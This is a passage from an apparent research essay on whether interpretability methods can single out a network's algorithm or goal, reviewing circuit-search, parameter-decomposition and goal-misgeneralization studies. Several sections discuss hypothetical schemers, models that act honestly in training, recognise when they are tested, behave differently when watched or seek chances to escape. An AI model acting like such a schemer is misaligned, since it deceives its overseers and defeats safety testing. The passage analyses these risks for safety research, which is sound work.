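It answers 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ is greater than ½.

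| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Whole sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons detect "A without B" and "B without A". The last two together count the inputs that are on and cancel the count if both are on. If we delete either pair, the other still gives the right answer for every input. Four larger subsets of the neurons also work, so six of the 15 non-empty subsets compute XOR on their own. Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for a part of a network that reproduces the whole network's behavior.

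Even if we say that this network runs two algorithms at once, which would be a definite fact about it, the role of a single neuron can still be ambiguous. The neuron h₃ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, it detects that at least one input is on, and with a cutoff between 1 and 2, it detects that both are. Either reading is consistent with the network's answers, because h₁ and h₂ already determine those answers.

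### Exhaustive searches of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability ever single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Researchers can look for a circuit first and interpret it afterward. A circuit passed if it got every answer right with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in the circuit, and passed if the gates' values matched the neurons' activations at every step. In this one network, 85 circuits passed, and they had 45,543 passing interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

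Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In the standard test, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input but overwrite some neurons with their activations from another input, then make the corresponding change to a variable in the algorithm. The match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every swap. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

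They then trained networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search left out the largest circuits. The median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

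These totals exaggerate the problem for classifying goals, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A mechanist can put both in one class. But explanations that used different algorithms also passed the tests, and those remain incompatible however the mechanist treats location.

Larger networks do more tasks, which might leave room for fewer alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

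### When any algorithm fits

Passing an interchange test may be only weak evidence about a network's mechanism. A variable in an algorithm need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often look for a transformation of the activations that isolates it. They usually allow only linear transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network perfectly matches any algorithm with the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, which means the activations contain all the information in the input. A complicated enough transformation can then carry out the algorithm itself.

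Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". They found transformations that matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights, and these transformations achieved 100% accuracy on the interchange test.

It is implausible that a random network is already running the algorithm, so this result shows that the test is too weak. That many algorithms pass it is therefore not good evidence that trained networks lack definite mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues also found that the transformation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that training builds something a stricter test could detect. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

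### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't exhaustively search a language model, but they can test parts of one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires a model to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their activations from a simpler question whose answer is Simba usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

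Intervening on the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. Disrupting a model's answer is also easier than producing it, so neither subset is necessarily a complete mechanism.

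Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, varying how common the words or word fragments in the sequence were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare words or fragments also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of a circuit's performance on their own.

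Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorized answer when given another. In the six models where direct tests had confirmed the two rules used different components, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. For the copying task, the researchers conclude that circuit-finding algorithms return one of a set of interchangeable circuits.

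This conclusion doesn't always hold. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts could reasonably make differently, and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether two circuits represent one mechanism therefore has to be tested in each case.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

To sort parameter settings into classes, a mechanist doesn't have to describe any network's algorithm. It is enough to know whether two networks run the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly explains it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations:

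A₁ is equivalent to A₂ if and only if every network that implements A₁ also implements A₂, and vice versa

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate some. They take one of the two networks being compared and alter components that earlier tests found irrelevant to the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then test whether the network's internal activations are more similar to those of this variant or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.

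If the two networks run the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer one only about half the time. Let p be the fraction of comparisons in which it is closer, averaged over both networks. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

It is 1 if p is 50%, 0.1 if p is 95% and 0 if the variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different algorithms had lower scores, averaging 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

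Sun and Toneva also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that models within each family used the same circuit but that the families differed. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which they could not explain.

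This is the most direct evidence that researchers can recognize a shared mechanism in networks with different weights. But generating variants requires knowing which components are irrelevant, and researchers learn this from circuit-finding methods that can give more than one answer. The scores are also continuous, so a score of 0.43 could mean that two sorting methods are the same mechanism or different ones, depending on how much detail we count. Sun and Toneva accept that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

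The tests covered only algorithms for narrow tasks. Nobody has yet used congruity to compare a coin-seeking agent with one that moves right. Such a comparison might not isolate the goal, because two agents could have very similar activations for recognizing enemies and planning jumps but different goals.

### Mechanisms as vectors in parameter space

Another approach looks for mechanisms in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose that a mechanism is a vector in parameter space, meaning a list with one number for every weight in the network. Suppose a language model has a single mechanism for storing the fact that the sky is blue. One vector would describe that mechanism even if its weights were scattered over many layers. Removing the vector from the network's parameters should affect the model's outputs only when the model uses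 that fact.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's parameters θ into components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A network's parameters can be split into components in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for components that meet three conditions. They must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original parameters. They must be minimal, meaning that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each must also be simple, meaning that it uses as few layers and independent directions as possible.

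To see what each condition does, take a network with two weights, (3, 2), that turns inputs u and v into outputs 3u and 2v. Only one input is nonzero at a time.

| Decomposition | Faithful? | Components needed per input | Is each component simple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) + (0, 2) | yes | 1 | yes |
| (3, 2) | yes | 1 | no, it handles both inputs |
| (1, 2) + (2, 0) | yes | 2 when u is nonzero, 1 when v is | no, the first handles both inputs |
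| (3, 0) + (0, 1) | no | – | – |

Only the first decomposition meets all three conditions. But if u and v are always nonzero together, that decomposition needs two components for every input, while the undivided network needs only one. Splitting the network then improves simplicity but worsens minimality. The best decomposition of the same network therefore depends on the data and on how much weight we give each condition.

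Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. In one, a layer compresses five inputs into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The intended decomposition has five components, one per input, which is more than standard ways of factoring the weight matrix can find. The method recovered all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but they were about 11% too short. In another test, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, although some components also handled part of a second one. This mixing was more common when the computation was spread over two layers.

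These results show that the method can recover a decomposition that researchers already consider correct, but it required a lot of compute and worked only for a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute by using simpler building blocks and training a second network to predict which blocks the original network needs for each input. They then removed random amounts of the other blocks to check that the output stayed the same. This version recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

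*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a further version of the method to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters. Besides removing unneeded parts at random, this version searches for the combination whose removal would do the most damage. Without this search, the decomposition could have a separate component for every training example that gives the right output there, which would make it a lookup table with no connection to how the network works.

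The model's weight matrices split into about 10,000 active parts, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. Many parts had a recognizable role, such as predicting emoticons. But with only the parts marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search could also find parts marked as unneeded that drastically changed the output when removed together.

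Running the method again on the same model with a different random seed gave different parts. The average cosine similarity between each part and its closest match in the other run was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained decompositions. The runs therefore agreed to some extent, but not enough to suggest that they had found the same set of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has "an entire space" of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. They consider agreement between runs less important than whether the parts are faithful to how the network computes.

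*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. Researchers could, in principle, choose inputs where a goal should matter. But none of these experiments has isolated a goal, and each decomposition describes only one network. Reordering a network's neurons would change the vector for the same mechanism, so researchers would still need a rule for matching mechanisms across parameter space.

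### How specific is a goal?

Even a complete and unique account of a network's algorithm might leave its goal unclear. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning by a certain margin or in less than a certain time.

A tennis-playing agent could keep track of the score only to decide how much risk to take, so finding a representation of the margin inside it wouldn't settle whether the margin is part of its goal. Failing to find one wouldn't settle this either. Rajcic and Søgaard, for example, imagine a mouse that searches for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. Training a classifier to recognize goals from a network's activations doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever labels the training examples has already assumed a level of detail for describing goals.

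Behavioral measures have the same problem. Under the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes for that goal. Against a weak opponent, the best way to win may also be the best way to win by a wide margin. Assuming either goal then leads to the same predictions, so the agent gets the same score for both.

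A stronger opponent could separate the goal of winning from the goal of winning by a wide margin. Suppose steady play wins 90% of matches but only 20% by a wide margin, while aggressive play wins 60% of matches and 50% by a wide margin. An agent that only wants to win should play steadily, and one that wants a wide margin should play aggressively. But this test doesn't show whether the agent also cares how long the match lasts. With 20 optional conditions, the goal has 2^20 (about a million) versions, and each test can separate only versions that call for different play.

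The behavioral rule can still sort parameter settings into classes because it only compares outputs, but a class we label "the intended goal" may contain agents with many finer-grained goals.

Always using the coarsest description doesn't solve this, because it can omit a condition that makes a model dangerous. "Help the user" and "help the user while someone is watching" differ by only one condition, as do "seek the coin" and "seek the coin except at night". Always using the finest description would multiply the number of goals without adding any volume in parameter space. A reasonable compromise is to count only the conditions that would change whether the agent does harm in some stated range of situations. But a mechanist who does this is using behavior to decide which differences in mechanism matter.

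### Accepting several explanations

One reply is that a network doesn't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations could be good enough if they help people predict or control a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

For comparing goals, the explanations need to agree only about the goal. If every acceptable explanation of a network says that it plans toward the coin, we can put it in the coin-seeking class even if they disagree about how it plans. When they disagree about the goal itself, we can leave the network unclassified and calculate a range:

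share where all explanations say G ≤ share with goal G ≤ share where at least one says G

Suppose networks with 30% of the posterior mass are schemers under every acceptable explanation, networks with 50% are honest under every acceptable explanation, and the remaining 20% are schemers under some and honest under others. The probability of a schemer is then between 30% and 50%. This range is useful and doesn't require each network to have a unique mechanism, but it depends on strict standards for which explanations are acceptable. If any algorithm with the right outputs is acceptable, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every network might have both kinds of explanation, and the range would be 0% to 100%.

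### Choosing the simplest explanation

The other reply is to accept only the simplest explanation, but explanations can tie for simplest. In the four-neuron example, the two smallest circuits have two neurons each and implement different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node.

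Comparing explanations by simplicity also requires a way to measure it. Parameter decomposition uses the number of independent directions a component uses and how often it is needed to process an input. Bushnaq and colleagues regard these as proxies and say that the field lacks a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is. The local learning coefficient can't compare the simplicity of different explanations of one network, because it is a property of the parameter setting, which they all share.

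This lack is more serious for counting arguments, because they use simplicity to predict which goal training will produce. If researchers also use simplicity to decide which goal each network has, they may assume the conclusion when they classify the networks. Suppose that the honest explanation is always the simpler one for the disputed 20% in the example above. The rule would then count those networks as honest and put the probability of a schemer at 30%. A measure of simplicity that made the schemer's goal simpler would put it at 50%, even though the networks and the way training selects them would be the same.

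Restricting the candidate explanations, for example to those with linear transformations or those with the fewest components, can also make one unique merely by excluding its rivals. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* makes a similar point about weights. Even if only one setting in a restricted class computes a function, settings outside the class may compute it too.

A simplicity rule could still be useful if researchers had independent reasons for it. They could choose a measure by how well it recovers known mechanisms in networks built for the purpose, as Sun and Toneva did, and Braun and colleagues, and fix it before looking at networks whose goals are in dispute. They could also repeat the comparison with several measures. If schemers ranked first under all of them, it would matter little which measure was correct. So far, the networks with known mechanisms sort lists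 or compute simple functions, and a measure's success on these tasks is weak evidence that it would correctly identify a goal.

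## Whether mechanism predicts behavior outside training

Even if a network has many acceptable explanations, researchers could rank them by how well they predict its behavior on new inputs. Defenders of the mechanistic view consider such predictions its main advantage, because developers need to know how a model will act in situations they haven't tested. A reductionist can accept every correct prediction and still say that a mechanism is only evidence about behavior, as dark clouds are evidence of rain.

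### From data to structure to behavior

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that patterns in the training data shape a network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network generalizes. Fine-tuning on examples of good behavior and reinforcement learning from human ratings both change the data, so they control the structure only indirectly. Safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which they take as a sign that it produces only shallow structures. They conclude that testing alone cannot show that a widely deployed AI system is safe.

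Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes a similar case with the example of a schemer, which would behave like an honest model in training but not in deployment. To address this, Hoogland proposes tracing each kind of generalization to the structure responsible for it.

One objection is that machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of structure, so trial and error may be enough for alignment too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of steam engines. Engineers improved them by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose there were fatal accidents, and safe design came to depend on thermodynamics. The same history also gives some support to behavioral testing. Hoogland notes that after a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended better iron, safety valves and pressure tests.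 A pressure test is a behavioral test under unusual conditions, but it works because a boiler can't recognize that it is being tested, and a scheming model might.

A network's weights trivially determine its behavior, so the claim about structure is interesting only if a partial description, based on training inputs alone, predicts behavior on other inputs. To favor the mechanistic view, this description should identify something that helps produce the behavior, and it should predict better than information that is easier to get, such as how developers trained the network or what it does on a few unusual inputs. If simple behavioral tests predict just as well, or if the internal signs are only side effects, the behavioral view gains support. Such results could show whether looking inside the network is the best way to find a difference in goals, but they could not refute the reductionist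 claim that every such difference shows up on some possible input.

### Which proxy did the agents learn?

The coin-seeking and right-going agents are the standard example of networks that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent stays competent, and they proposed a behavioral test for this that compares the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some reward with the path's probability under policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to where the goal had been in training, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

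They also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimates peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The actor reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

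According to the critic's estimates, the agent valued being at the wall. Anyone who used those estimates to predict its behavior would have expected it to stop there, and would have been wrong 114 times. This is a problem for definitions like Ngo's, which identify a policy's goals by what correlates with its own estimates of value. A mechanist can reply that these were the wrong estimates to use, because the critic doesn't choose actions. That is reasonable, but it means that after finding a representation of value, we still need to know whether it controls what the agent does.

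*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a behavioral test of an agent's reasons. If we guarantee an outcome and the agent acts as before, it wasn't acting to bring that outcome about. In the paper's CoinRun example, the agent continued to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin.

### The same training, different preferences

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it picked the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its choices seemed to depend more on color than on shape.

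Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Within each batch, they changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others the gem. The agents receive red, green and blue as separate channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had arbitrarily learned to find the yellow line through one channel or another. An agent that relies on the red channel would barely detect a green line.

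If this is right, an agent's choice between a red line and a green one should predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. It did so in part, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which doesn't fit a simple preference for one color channel. The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

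The same kind of data and the same training procedure produced different preferences in these agents, which complicates the claim that data shape structure. Results from a single test with unfamiliar objects explained about half the variation in another test, and a predictor based on the networks' internals should do better than that. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the mechanism from the agents' choices, so their results don't show whether examining the networks would have predicted those choices better.

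### Inside a maze-solving agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked inside an agent of this type, which navigated mazes containing cheese. It identified 11 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, that seemed to track the cheese. The researchers could send the agent to other squares by editing these activations. They scored each edit by how probable it made the path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, editing a single channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have tracked it in other ways that the researchers hadn't found.

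This is a successful prediction about what happens when someone edits the network, which is different from predicting what an unaltered network will do in an unfamiliar maze. It is also unclear whether the channels are part of the agent's goal. They might record where the cheese is, in which case editing them gives the agent a false belief and leaves its goal unchanged. Both interpretations predict that the agent will go to the chosen square.

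Findings about one agent may not carry over to another. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* looked for similar channels in an agent that had to collect several kinds of object, and reports that the network didn't develop specialized channels for choosing its next target. It marked regions of the maze with strongly negative activations, which became much more positive as the agent collected the objects.

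### Networks that rely on a planted cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked how networks with different mechanisms are arranged in parameter space. They added a small box to photographs of ten kinds of object and positioned it according to the kind. A network could classify these pictures by recognizing the object or just by finding the box. Networks trained on pictures with boxes came to rely on the boxes, while networks trained on pictures without boxes relied on the objects.

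The researchers then examined the settings between a network θ₁ of one type and a network θ₂ of the other. The straight path between them mixes their weights in changing proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

Performance got worse partway along this path, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match the two networks as closely as possible. But they easily found curved paths along which performance stayed good. With enough spare parameters, some path of low loss must exist between any two such networks. Low training loss therefore doesn't divide parameter space into a separate region for each mechanism.

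Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have no straight low-loss path between them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons, they must use different mechanisms. A barrier of high loss on the path would then be a useful predictor, because one can look for it using only ordinary training data. They proved the conjecture for a simplified case and supported it with experiments on fine-tuning. They took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on 2,500 pictures without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning usually left a network connected to its starting point by a straight low-loss path. They also designed a method to create a barrier on that path and encourage the network to ignore the box. The table gives the accuracy of networks first trained on data in which 60% of the pictures had boxes.

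| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that creates a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for the object | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, object replaced | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on pictures without boxes, but the other rows show that they work differently. When the box indicated one kind of object and the picture showed another, the ordinary network gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. The other network did so at about the rate expected by chance. However, the new method also uses the original pictures with boxes during fine-tuning and includes a separate term that encourages the network to ignore the box, so the barrier alone doesn't explain its success.

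This seems like strong support for the mechanistic view until we look at how the paper defines a mechanism. An intervention changes one feature of the input, such as the position of the box. A network is invariant to the intervention if the change doesn't increase its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions:

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

This definition tests mechanism entirely through behavior on altered inputs. It would put two networks in the same class if both relied on the box but detected it with completely different circuits. It is therefore closer to a behavioral rule with a well-chosen set of inputs. In CoinRun, the definition would separate an agent that goes right from one that seeks the coin, because moving the coin would increase only the first agent's loss. To separate a schemer from an honest model, someone would have to think of varying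 the opportunity to escape and be able to do it safely.

### Forecasting a rule from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran a more direct test. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or neither, like ((().

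All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which satisfy only the counting rule. Some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected most. Another 18 accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule in training, because it misclassifies half of the invalid strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from an early stage of training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on strings like those in training. All 18 had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused parts. A mechanism with no detectable effect in training can apparently determine behavior outside it, even in a network with a single layer.

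To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads only on strings like those used in training. Some heads, which they call hierarchical, consistently separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. The researchers predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this was correct for 96% of those with such a head. However, 32% of the networks that followed the nesting rule had no hierarchical head.

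Given these figures, for every 100 networks that follow the nesting rule, a class defined by the head would contain 68 of them and about three networks that don't. Membership would be a good guide to behavior, but measuring the size of the class would underestimate how often training produces the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also compared the head with two other predictors: five simple statistics about attention, and the training settings alone (depth, width and weight decay). They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

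| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen networks with the same training settings, those settings predicted a network's behavior outside training better than internal measurements did. When the settings were unfamiliar, they had almost no predictive value, but the internal measurements kept much of theirs. Developers with a new model are closer to the second situation, though the researchers could score only six combinations of settings this way.

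The results support mechanism less strongly once we consider what the heads do. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the pattern. Networks with a head that favored the violations in the new strings then followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with a head that favored the other positions followed it more often. Heads of the second kind are a sign that a network follows the nesting rule, but they make it do so less often, so they aren't part of the mechanism a mechanist would use to classify the network.

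The heads' effect on familiar strings was also a poor predictor of their effect on new ones (correlation 0.24). Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on training-type strings by only 0.6% on average, but its effect on the new strings was often large. Researchers who test a circuit by disabling it on ordinary inputs may therefore miss a part that matters on unusual ones.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. Attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary predicted which rule a model would follow, with a score of 0.76, but disabling these heads barely changed the models' behavior.

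Li and colleagues are openly instrumentalist and conclude that an internal pattern can help predict behavior whether or not it causes that behavior. The poisoned image classifier's smaller local volume may be useful in the same way. This instrumentalist view fits the reductionist's reply well because it treats a network's internals as evidence about its behavior.

### Predicting correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal role matters more. They predicted whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly after a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different currency symbol in a question about prices.

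The researchers' best method starts from an algorithm that the model is known to use, with intermediate variables such as "the price is above the lower limit". To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, the method takes the activations that encode one of these variables in that question and inserts them into questions the model has already answered correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm implies, it predicts a correct answer to the new question. This method performed best in eight of ten tests with altered questions. When the researchers changed the currency format, it scored 0.856 on the same kind of 0.5-to-1 scale, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence and 0.627 for a classifier that read activations at the end of the question.

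The method is weaker when researchers know less about the mechanism. On unaltered multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. The method also needs the new question itself, so it can't warn developers about a situation that nobody has thought of. Whether an answer is correct is also a separate question from which goal a model has, since a schemer could work out the correct answer and choose to give another.

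The two papers' findings about causes are compatible. Huang and colleagues compared answers from one model, where a broken step in the usual algorithm is likely to cause a mistake. Li and colleagues compared different models, where a feature that predicts a rule may develop alongside it while being harmless or counterproductive.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to rank whole networks. Their score compares the circuits that an image classifier uses for each class of object in different visual styles:

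score = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

Suppose a classifier's dog circuits in two styles have a similarity of 0.9, its cat circuits have a similarity of 0.8, and the dog–cat pairs have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the same-class average minus the different-class average, or 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6. A high score means the classifier handles each class in the same way whatever the style. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy in a style not used to compute the score. The correlation was 0.58 for a common method that compares activations.

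This is the strongest predictive result for internal structure, but the classifiers differed in architecture and training method. In Li and colleagues' experiment, that kind of information was the best predictor on familiar settings, so a fair comparison has to include it. The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Banerjee and colleagues assume, based on their experiments, that more accurate classifiers have higher scores. They then show that the probability of ranking two classifiers in the wrong order is at most σ²/(Mm²), where M is the number of styles sampled, m is the average gap between the two scores and σ is the gap's standard deviation. With m = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, this limit is 10% for 40 styles, but it is 100%, and so no guarantee, for the four styles in their main dataset.

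*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability. These experiments also predicted rules and accuracy, not goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents would allow a fairer test of goals, because agents in the same batch differ only in their random seed, so predictions couldn't rely on differences in training settings. Researchers could measure how strongly each agent relies on each color channel, using only mazes with the original yellow line, and then predict its choices between unfamiliar objects. The mechanistic view would have a clear success if these measurements explained much more than the 56% of variation that one behavioral test explains, and if disabling the channel changed the agent's choices as expected. If a few trial choices predicted the rest just as well, researchers would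 have little reason to study these agents' internals.

A predictor for schemers would be harder to build. Li and colleagues could check their predictions because they knew how all 270 networks behaved on the new strings. For schemers, researchers would have to develop the predictor on models deliberately trained to scheme, then apply it to models that had learned to scheme on their own. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar settings suggests that a predictor would lose some accuracy even between networks much more alike than these two kinds of schemers.
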